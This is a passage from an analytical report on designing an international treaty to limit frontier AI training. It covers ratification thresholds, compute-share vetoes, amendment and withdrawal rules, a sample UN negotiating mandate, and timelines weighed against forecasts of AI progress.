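The formula also gave vetoes to states that nobody expected to test a weapon, such as Bangladesh and Colombia. A shorter list would have helped only a little, because seven of the nine missing states have nuclear weapons, and most of those seven would have been on any list of indispensable states. Russia's reversal also shows that a state that has ratified a treaty may be able to take its veto back until the treaty is in force.

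If the treaty's entry into force is delayed, Article XIV provides for a conference at which the states that have ratified can decide by consensus how to speed up the remaining ratifications. The conference cannot drop a state from the list, and the states cannot amend the list either, because the treaty's amendment procedure is available only once it is in force. At their meeting in September 2025, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the listed states that had not ratified.

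The treaty has still achieved something. Its monitoring network has 307 certified facilities and proved useful when North Korea tested nuclear weapons. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

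### Russia's bargaining power over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). It did not name any state whose ratification was required.

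At first no single state could block the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by states with 55 per cent of the emissions counted toward entry into force. The United States had 36 per cent, so the other states could reach the threshold with their 64 per cent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, they had only 9 percentage points to spare. Russia had 17 per cent, so its ratification became vital, according to UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005).

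Each refusal made the remaining ratifications more important. Australia also stayed out, which removed about 2 per cent more and cut the margin to about 7 percentage points. UNFCCC (2010), the climate convention's secretariat, lists Germany's share as 7.4 per cent, which would have given Germany a veto too if it had not already ratified.

Russia used its position in negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization. The European Union agreed terms in May 2004, and President Putin promised to move faster towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November. Its foreign ministry pointed out that the protocol could take effect only with Russian participation, according to ENN's *Russia Formally Notifies U.N. of Kyoto Acceptance*. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, without the United States, which then produced about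 24 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

### A threshold based on computing power

Negotiators could write a similar rule for frontier AI, using shares of the world's AI computing power instead of emissions. Suppose the United States has 70 per cent, China has 15 per cent and three other states have 5 per cent each. One state alone can block the treaty if the other four together fall short of the threshold.

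| Share of computing power required | Who can block alone | Who else can block |
|---|---|---|
| At least 55% | The United States | Nobody. If China and the three smaller states all refuse, the United States still has 70% |
| At least 90% | The United States or China | The three smaller states, if all of them refuse |
| At least 96% | Any of the five | – |

At 55 per cent, the United States could also meet the threshold by itself. The treaty could then take effect without China unless it set another condition, such as a minimum number of parties. A 90 per cent threshold would guarantee that both countries had joined before the treaty took effect, but it would also give each of them a veto.

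Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of the total and China about 10 per cent. With those shares, the United States could still block the treaty at either threshold. At the 90 per cent threshold, China could block it with 10.1 per cent but not with 9.9 per cent, so a rounding error could decide whether China had a veto.

The unit of measurement would matter just as much. According to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, because it relies more on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share at around 11 per cent by electrical power and assumes it will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031. Any of these shares would give China a veto if the threshold were 90 per cent.

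Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner. If an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia, its chips would add to Malaysia's share if counted by location, but to the American share if counted by owner. Governments would argue over the method because each would know which one gave it a veto. Smuggled chips and rented computing power would cause similar arguments.

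Kyoto avoided some of this by fixing emissions shares at their 1990 level. That stopped governments from arguing about each new set of figures, but Russia kept its weight even after its emissions had fallen sharply. Shares of computing power would go out of date much faster. If negotiators already know that they need the United States and China, they would do better to name them in the entry-into-force rule.

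### The opposite danger

A low threshold avoids these vetoes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, needs only five ratifications to enter into force. But if a treaty limiting frontier training had the same rule, five cautious governments could bind themselves while the companies they feared most kept training frontier models.

A government can protect itself by waiting until its rivals have ratified, but if every government waits, the treaty never enters into force. A ratification threshold solves this by letting a government ratify early without taking on the obligations alone.

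A low threshold for entry into force sometimes puts useful pressure on the states that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which started a 180-day countdown even though neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the convention's executive council, and its chemical companies would face trade restrictions. The US Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it in November 1997.

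A frontier AI treaty could try the same gamble, but its early members would risk more. States without chemical weapons gave up little while they waited for the two main possessors to join, but a state with a frontier AI developer could lose its place in the industry during a similarly long wait. The United States would also be under less pressure to join if the members had little that American companies needed.

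### Thresholds that do less damage

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by only three named states (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) plus any 40 others, and it entered into force less than two years after it opened for signature. A treaty limiting AI training could require ratification by the United States and China plus any ten or twenty other states. Naming another state would give the parties more assurance, but it would also give that state a veto over entry into force, so negotiators should leave a state off the list if the treaty could achieve most of its purpose without it.

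Different parts of a treaty can also have different thresholds for entry into force. Incident reporting could begin after ten ratifications, a chip register once the main supplier states had joined, and a training limit once both the United States and China had. If the Netherlands, as a main supplier, refused to join, the register would be delayed but incident reporting could still begin.

A treaty can make an obligation depend on what a particular rival does. The London naval treaty of 1936 limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 inches if Japan or any other party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the higher limit applied. A frontier AI treaty could hold Britain or France to a training limit only while the United States and China were bound by it. But a rival could then release everyone from the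 limit by staying out.

Two rivals may each want the other to ratify first. They can solve this by depositing their ratifications on the same day. The UNFCCC's list shows that Finland, France, Germany and Greece did so for the Kyoto Protocol on 31 May 2002, as part of a joint European ratification.

#### Starting before the threshold is met

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree. Provisional application can last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

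Signatories to a frontier AI treaty could apply parts of it provisionally while their parliaments considered it. They could start sharing incident reports, training inspectors and recording chip shipments. Provisional application works less well for a limit on AI training because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. A government might reasonably hesitate to hold its own companies to the limit when other states could withdraw so easily.

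A waiver can also let a treaty take effect despite a missing ratification. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to enter into force only when every state in the region had joined and several other conditions were met, but each state could waive these conditions for itself. By 1969 the treaty was in force among a group of states that had waived them. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and were not bound until 1994. Cuba, the last to join, ratified in 2002.

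If the threshold were still unmet after, say, two years, an AI treaty could let the states that had ratified it hold a conference and bring it into force among themselves. The conference under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no such power. A decision to bring the AI treaty into force in this way should bind only the governments that vote for it, since a government that ratified because it expected China to be bound has not agreed to the same limit without China.

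### Changing a limit that is already in force

Scher and colleagues recognise that a limit on computing power may need revision as algorithms improve. The amendment rule determines whether one party can block a revision.

| Rule | How the parties change a limit | What a dissenting party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by consensus | All of them agree | Keep the old limit in force for everybody |
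| Vienna Convention default | The willing parties accept an amendment | Keep the old limit for itself |
| Vote with a right to object | A large majority votes for the change | Exempt itself by objecting in time |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | A qualified majority votes for the change | Comply or withdraw |

Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an ordinary amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, with none voting against. That suits a complete ban, which rarely needs new numerical limits. Under a limit on AI training, a government whose companies benefited from an outdated threshold could keep it in place by voting no.

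The International Whaling Commission has used the third rule. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to halt commercial whaling. Norway objected, so it was not bound, and its whalers still hunt. The halt did apply to most countries, but a training limit that let countries opt out by objecting would probably fail, because the first AI power to object would give the others a strong reason to follow.

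#### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers through a procedure called adjustment. They receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting and try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a vote of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change then binds every party about six months after the official notice, with no further ratification and no right to opt out.

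The parties have relied on consensus in practice, so nobody knows how a large state would react to losing such a vote. Still, they have made major changes quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals in richer countries by 2000, and two years later they changed the deadline to 1996.

The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a new group of chemicals. They need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They added hydrofluorocarbons this way in 2016, and the United States did not ratify the change until 2022. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, the parties could lower a training limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations by adjustment, but would need an amendment to extend the treaty from training to the use of finished models.

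The double majority is the most useful part of the procedure for AI, since it stops states without frontier developers from outvoting those that have them. But its effect depends on how many states have frontier developers. If only the United States and China do, a majority of that group requires both, so each has a veto again. If five states do, three could outvote the other two, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to that in advance.

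The protocol's original 1987 rule required adjustments to have the support of two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least half of the parties' combined consumption of the chemicals. If the same rule applied to the invented computing shares, the United States could block any adjustment but the others could outvote China, so a Chinese negotiator would presumably reject it.

If neither power will give up its veto, the treaty can make the veto less harmful by including a schedule that lowers the limit every year unless the parties agree to stop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after one year and 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two to keep pace. A state that vetoed every change would then leave the yearly reductions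 in place. Governments might find such a schedule harder to accept at the start, because the estimate could be wrong.

### Withdrawal and how much notice to give

A state that is outvoted on a change can still leave the agreement. If it is a key state, its threat to leave works much like a veto, and other parties will take it into account before they call a vote. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 explicitly provided that notice from one power would end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

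Omitting the withdrawal clause might not keep every state in the agreement. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw from a treaty without such a clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. A government that felt trapped might break the treaty instead. Finke thinks this is more likely if an AI agreement leaves states too little control over their own policy.

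Finke recommends four months' notice, for use only in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far also took four months. If an outsider with enough chips started building one, a party that gave notice then could resume training by the time the outsider was ready, and so stay ahead.

Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, the test ban treaty six and the treaty banning nuclear weapons twelve. The non-proliferation and test ban treaties also require the departing state to name the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, though the state itself judges whether they do.

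Finke's reasoning depends on the parties being unable to reliably detect growth in an outsider's computing power. If they could track chips well, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period. He also says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. But he leaves out the possibility that a party changes its mind about the danger, which may be the more likely reason for the United States or China to withdraw.

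A departing AI power could use the four-month notice period to prepare a training run, since it would already have the chips and data centres, and start the run on the day its withdrawal took effect. The other parties would need to keep inspecting its facilities until then. They could also reserve the right to suspend their own limits on the same date, so that they would not have to wait another four months to respond.

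An end date gives dissenters another chance to block the agreement. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If an extension needed everyone's consent, a single state could end the limits by refusing, without having to withdraw or explain itself. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of the parties might be enough to move the agreement to its next phase. Negotiators could apply the same idea to extensions, but they would have to decide at the start which states belonged to the subset.

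## What a negotiating mandate for frontier AI would have to say

The sponsors of a frontier AI mandate will be tempted to keep its wording vague so that governments that disagree can all vote for it. But those governments resume the argument once talks begin, and by then the wording usually favours one side.

### Subject and legal form

A mandate on "safe and trustworthy AI" would not require any government to accept that the talks covered training. It would suit governments that want to protect their companies from limits, as well as those that would rather discuss funding and access to chips.

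Broad wording in a mandate can leave the main question open. The resolution behind the UN's talks on plastic pollution calls for an approach that covers the full life cycle of plastics, yet delegates still disagree about limits on production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. A phrase like "the full life cycle of AI" could cause a similar dispute over limits on training, so sponsors who want a training limit should name that limit in the mandate.

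Villalobos and Maas favour a treaty with a wide scope and specific obligations where governments already largely agree. For frontier AI, that would probably mean starting with incident reports and some testing, and leaving training limits for later. The mandate should still list training limits, or an opponent could argue that they fall outside the conference's subject. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024), written for the plastics talks, delegates would vote on such a challenge before voting on the proposal itself. Excluding military uses would make a mandate easier for the major powers to accept, but the exclusion should not cover everything a defence ministry does, or a government could escape a training limit by moving the work there.

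The word "instrument" in a mandate helps governments that prefer voluntary guidelines, because it leaves the legal form open. This happened in the autonomous weapons mandate of November 2026, which postponed the choice between a binding and a non-binding text until drafting ends, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters of binding rules then have to bargain over the content and again over whether it will be law. The word "treaty" avoids the second round but might keep the United States away from the talks.

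### Participants and technical advice

A mandate that simply invites all interested states favours rich governments, which can afford large delegations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the UN gave its yearly AI discussion no new money from the regular budget, so the discussion depends largely on voluntary contributions. If treaty talks were funded the same way, some governments might be unable to send anyone to vote.

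The European Union's voting rights also need a clear rule. UNEP's draft would let the EU cast one vote for each of its member states in the talks, but delegates could not agree on whether to count members absent from the vote. In a conference of 150 states with a two-thirds rule, 51 votes can block a text, and the EU's 27 would be more than half of that.

Camelli and de Mooij want AI companies included in the negotiations because a few of them control most frontier systems. They also warn that smaller states could end up negotiating with companies as well as governments. Unclear rules on observers favour the companies that can afford to lobby every delegation. Negotiators would get most of the information they need from companies by letting them give evidence but not draft the agreement.

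If the mandate calls for an "expert group" without defining it, the group could bring back a veto that the sponsors thought they had removed. UN groups of governmental experts have an established practice of making substantive recommendations only if every member agrees, and Ebo and Prizeman write that a single expert has sometimes prevented agreement on a report. An AI power could use such a group to delay the definition of a frontier model without objecting to the treaty. The UN's scientific panel on AI could supply facts, but its reports have to be non-prescriptive, so negotiators would need other advisers to tell them how low a training limit should be.

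### The chair, the deadline and failure

If the mandate is unclear about the chair's powers and the talks can only finish by consensus, a chair will tend to write for the delegations most likely to object. Environmental groups accused Julio Cordano, who chairs the plastics talks, of favouring the industry after he circulated a paper with optional wording that would exclude production limits. Cordano told the Associated Press that everybody had to be able to accept the treaty in the end. If a vote were possible, a chair could write for the governments in the middle.

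The chair should be able to propose a complete draft, and a majority should be able to replace it. UNEP's draft rules contain a similar check on the chair's rulings on points of order. Any delegation can appeal a ruling, and a majority of those voting can overturn it.

A deadline of "as soon as possible" suits governments that want no treaty and companies that expect to be ahead by the time there is one. A firm date is not much better if negotiators cannot decide by vote, because objectors can wait while the majority makes concessions to avoid ending without a treaty.

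If the mandate does not set out what happens if the talks fail, they may drift from one session to the next. That favours developers already training frontier models, because they can keep training them in the meantime. The sponsors could instead let willing states take the last draft and finish it elsewhere, but some of those states might then stop looking for a compromise too early.

### Why the decision rule comes first

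If the mandate leaves the rules of procedure to the conference, the conference may adopt them by consensus, as many UN bodies do out of habit. One government could then refuse to accept a draft clause that allows a two-thirds vote when efforts at consensus have failed. The others could spend the session arguing about the clause or start work without it. Starting without it would give the objecting government a veto over the whole treaty before anyone had proposed a limit on AI.

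According to Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*, Saudi Arabia and several other states objected during the 2023 plastics talks to a rule allowing a two-thirds vote "as a last resort", and the committee carried on under provisional rules and has never used the vote.

The General Assembly can prevent this by putting the decision rule in the mandate, which it adopts by majority. Ebo and Prizeman see a trend, particularly in the Assembly's disarmament committee, towards mandates that apply the Assembly's own rules, which permit votes. But a mandate that only refers to those rules would be a poor choice for frontier AI, because the Assembly's committees decide by simple majority. A leading AI power could then be outvoted 76 to 74, and it would know this when deciding whether to attend.

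Governments also find it easier to agree on a voting rule before they know which clauses they might lose. Once a draft contains a training limit, every delegation can count the limit's supporters and back whichever rule suits its own position. Alexandra Harrington, who chairs an international task force on plastic pollution, told Eco-Business that an early fight over voting would have shown what governments really intended. Some governments might leave the AI talks over such a fight, but if the United States or China left, the sponsors would know early that they needed another route to a training limit.

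### A sample mandate

The following text assumes that the General Assembly acts in March 2027. Delegates would have ten months to reach consensus before anyone could call a vote on the treaty.

1. The General Assembly convenes a conference to write a treaty on the training, testing and release of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The treaty will bind the states that join it.
2. The treaty will limit training runs, require outside tests before release, set up checks on compliance and provide for incident reports. Its rules will apply to every developer, public or private.
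3. Every UN member state may take part and has one vote. A fund will pay for delegates from states that could not otherwise send them. Companies and researchers may give evidence but may not draft or vote.
4. The conference will open by 1 May 2027 and finish by 30 April 2028. A majority of the registered states may extend it once, by up to six months.
5. Before 1 March 2028, the conference may adopt the treaty only by consensus. From that date, any state may call a vote on a text that delegations have had for at least 21 days, and two-thirds of the registered states can adopt it. This paragraph applies from the first meeting, and the rules of procedure may not change it.
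6. The chair will circulate a complete draft by 1 November 2027. A majority of the registered states may choose a different draft as the basis for talks.
7. Fifteen independent experts will answer the conference's technical questions in public within 30 days. They will report any disagreements and do not need consensus.
8. If the conference ends without a treaty, the chair will publish the latest draft, and any group of states may use it for a treaty of their own.

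Paragraph 5 bases the required majority on the number of registered states, so if 150 register, a text needs 100 votes and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This gives the AI powers some protection from a majority that cares little about the subject. But it also makes objectors' task easier, because they need only persuade other governments to abstain.

The fixed date removes any argument about whether efforts at consensus have been exhausted. But a majority sure of its 100 votes may stop compromising in January and wait for March.

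#### Adding a majority of key states

A variant of paragraph 5 would also require the two-thirds of registered states adopting the treaty to include at least four of these seven: China, France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is a concurrent majority, meaning that a text needs enough votes both among all participants and within a smaller group. The Montreal Protocol uses a similar test for changes to its limits, but this one would apply to the treaty text itself.

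The mandate has to name the seven states. If it referred only to "key states", objectors could spend months arguing about who qualified. Any list will leave out states with a good claim to be on it, such as Malaysia, which many chips may pass through.

The table tests both versions with 150 registered states.

| Who objects | Two-thirds of all participants | Two-thirds, including four of the seven |
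|---|---|---|
| One small state | It can delay the text until 1 March 2028, then loses | The same |
| The United States, while at least 100 others agree | The text passes, and the United States can stay outside | The text passes if four of the other six listed states agree |
| 110 states, while the United States, China and 38 others agree | The text of the two powers fails; the 110 could adopt a different one | The text of the two powers fails; the 110 could adopt a different one only with four of the other five listed states |

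The list is worded even-handedly, but it gives the United States an advantage in blocking a text. The United States would need three of the other six listed states to withhold their votes, and five of those six are its military allies. China would also need three, but it has no allies on the list. A Chinese negotiator might therefore ask for different states on the list or a higher requirement.

A majority of seven does not guarantee the consent of any particular state. To guarantee the consent of the United States and China, the mandate would have to name both as states that must agree, which would give each a veto over the text. The sponsors could instead put that requirement in the entry-into-force clause, so that a refusal by either power would keep the agreement from taking effect but would not stop the conference from finishing its work.

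In the last case, neither version lets the United States and China impose their text on the conference, but they can still sign it with each other. Without the list, the 110 could adopt a text that neither power accepts, whereas the list would let the two powers block that text by persuading two of the remaining five listed states. The majority gives up fairly little by accepting this protection for a limit on training, which needs both powers anyway. The protection would be harder to justify for incident reporting, which does not need both.

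### Combining the routes

Sponsors could use two forums at the same time, or start in one and move to another, though each move changes who can block the text.

| Combined route | Where a single state can block | Where it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| US-China core text, then a wider group, then the General Assembly | The United States or China can block the core text; any member of the wider group can block that group's additions if it decides by consensus | In the Assembly |
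| UN talks alongside a small group | Any member of the small group can block that group's text | In the UN talks, once the date for a vote has passed |
| Consensus forum, with the Assembly in reserve | Any member can block the text in the forum | In the Assembly, after supporters take the text there |

If the United States and China agree on a core text, they should decide before they approach anyone else whether it can take effect between the two of them. If it can, a chip supplier that dislikes the wider agreement can refuse its own cooperation but cannot undo the American and Chinese limits. If it needs the wider group's approval, any supplier in that group could hold them up.

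The General Assembly could then endorse the result but would not have to. Enough opposition there would defeat a resolution, but the founders could still open their treaty for signature. They would lose some political support and perhaps the help of the UN's staff. Even a successful vote might help less than they hoped. Ebo and Prizeman note that later negotiators are less likely to treat language adopted by vote as agreed.

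Opponents in the Assembly could also propose amendments at the last moment. Russia did this to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation, in September 2024. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. The United States and China would need similar support to protect a core text, and governments they had not consulted would have little reason to give it.

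Delegates could divide the work between parallel talks, with a small group negotiating training limits and a UN conference dealing with testing and incident reports. Camelli and de Mooij have outlined an agenda for the UN side, including a common framework for testing frontier models, shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. They intended it for the UN's yearly dialogue, but binding rules would need a separate mandate.

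Parallel talks also let a reluctant power stall by telling the UN conference to wait for the small group and telling the small group that the subject belongs at the UN. To prevent this, the UN mandate could invite the small group to submit a text on training limits by a fixed date, say 1 November 2027, and instruct the conference to continue whether or not it receives one. The two powers could still block training limits in the small group, but the rest of the treaty would not have to wait for them.

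Supporters eventually got the Arms Trade Treaty adopted by starting in a consensus forum and keeping the General Assembly as a fallback. This approach gives every member a chance to be heard, but a state that relies on its veto may not want to join the forum if it knows the text can move to the Assembly.

If speed matters most, parallel talks seem the best of these combinations, because a deadlock in one does not stop the other.

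### Deadlines and forecasts of AI progress

The table compares five earlier negotiations. The last column shows when a frontier AI treaty would be ready if talks began with a mandate in March 2027 and went at the pace of each earlier negotiation. The starting point for the landmine ban is Canada's invitation of October 1996.

| Treaty | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Same pace from March 2027 |
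|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | Just over 6 months | 3 years 6 months | Text in September 2027, in force in April 2031 |
| Landmine ban | 11 months | 17 months | Text in February 2028, in force in August 2029 |
| Climate convention | 17 months | 22 months | Text in August 2028, in force in June 2030 |
| Cybercrime convention | 5 years | Requires 40 ratifications | Text in March 2032 |
| High seas biodiversity treaty | 5 years 6 months | 2 years 7 months | Text in September 2032, in force in April 2035 |

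The nuclear weapons ban was negotiated quickly partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the climate convention partly because it left emission limits for later. A treaty to limit AI training would lose its main point if it left out the leading AI states or postponed the limit. Official deadlines are also an unreliable guide to how long talks will take. The plastics talks began in 2022 with a two-year timetable, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026), and will resume in March 2027. The partial nuclear test ban took effect about two months after it was signed in 1963, but years of failed talks came first.

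Some forecasters expect AI to change faster than any of these timetables allow. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

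Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised if the pace of progress were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the superhuman researcher would arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method they used.

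The group's earlier forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Progress then began to outpace the forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved the date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

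If the November forecast is right, an AI agreement that moved at the pace of any treaty in the table would enter into force too late, and only the pace of the nuclear weapons ban would produce even a text by the end of 2027. The sample mandate would also be too slow, because it allows no vote before March 2028. Governments would then have to rely on steps that need no ratification, such as the incident channel between the United States and China, national limits on training, or joint commitments that take effect at once. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast assumes no such slowdown, so a pause could give negotiators more time.

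If the superhuman researcher arrives earlier than forecast, in early 2027, the conference may not have opened yet. The deadline in the mandate would then hardly matter. The mandate could still be useful if it let the chair call an emergency session, but governments would mostly depend on the powers and contacts they already had.

The deadline would matter most if the forecast is a few years too early. If the superhuman researcher arrives in late 2030, a treaty negotiated and ratified as quickly as the landmine ban would have been in force for more than a year, and one that moved at the climate convention's pace would have been in force for a few months. At the pace of the cybercrime or high seas talks, governments would still be negotiating the text. A later forecast is therefore a weak reason to plan for slow talks.

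If AI progress turns out to be even slower, a short deadline might lead delegates to adopt rules before they understand what inspectors can check, or to lose a key state that needed another year. The extension in paragraph 4 would limit these risks, and it needs only a majority, so one objector could not end the talks by refusing it. Paragraph 5 fixes the vote for March 2028. If AI progressed faster than expected, the General Assembly could bring the vote forward with a new resolution, but the conference could not do so by itself.
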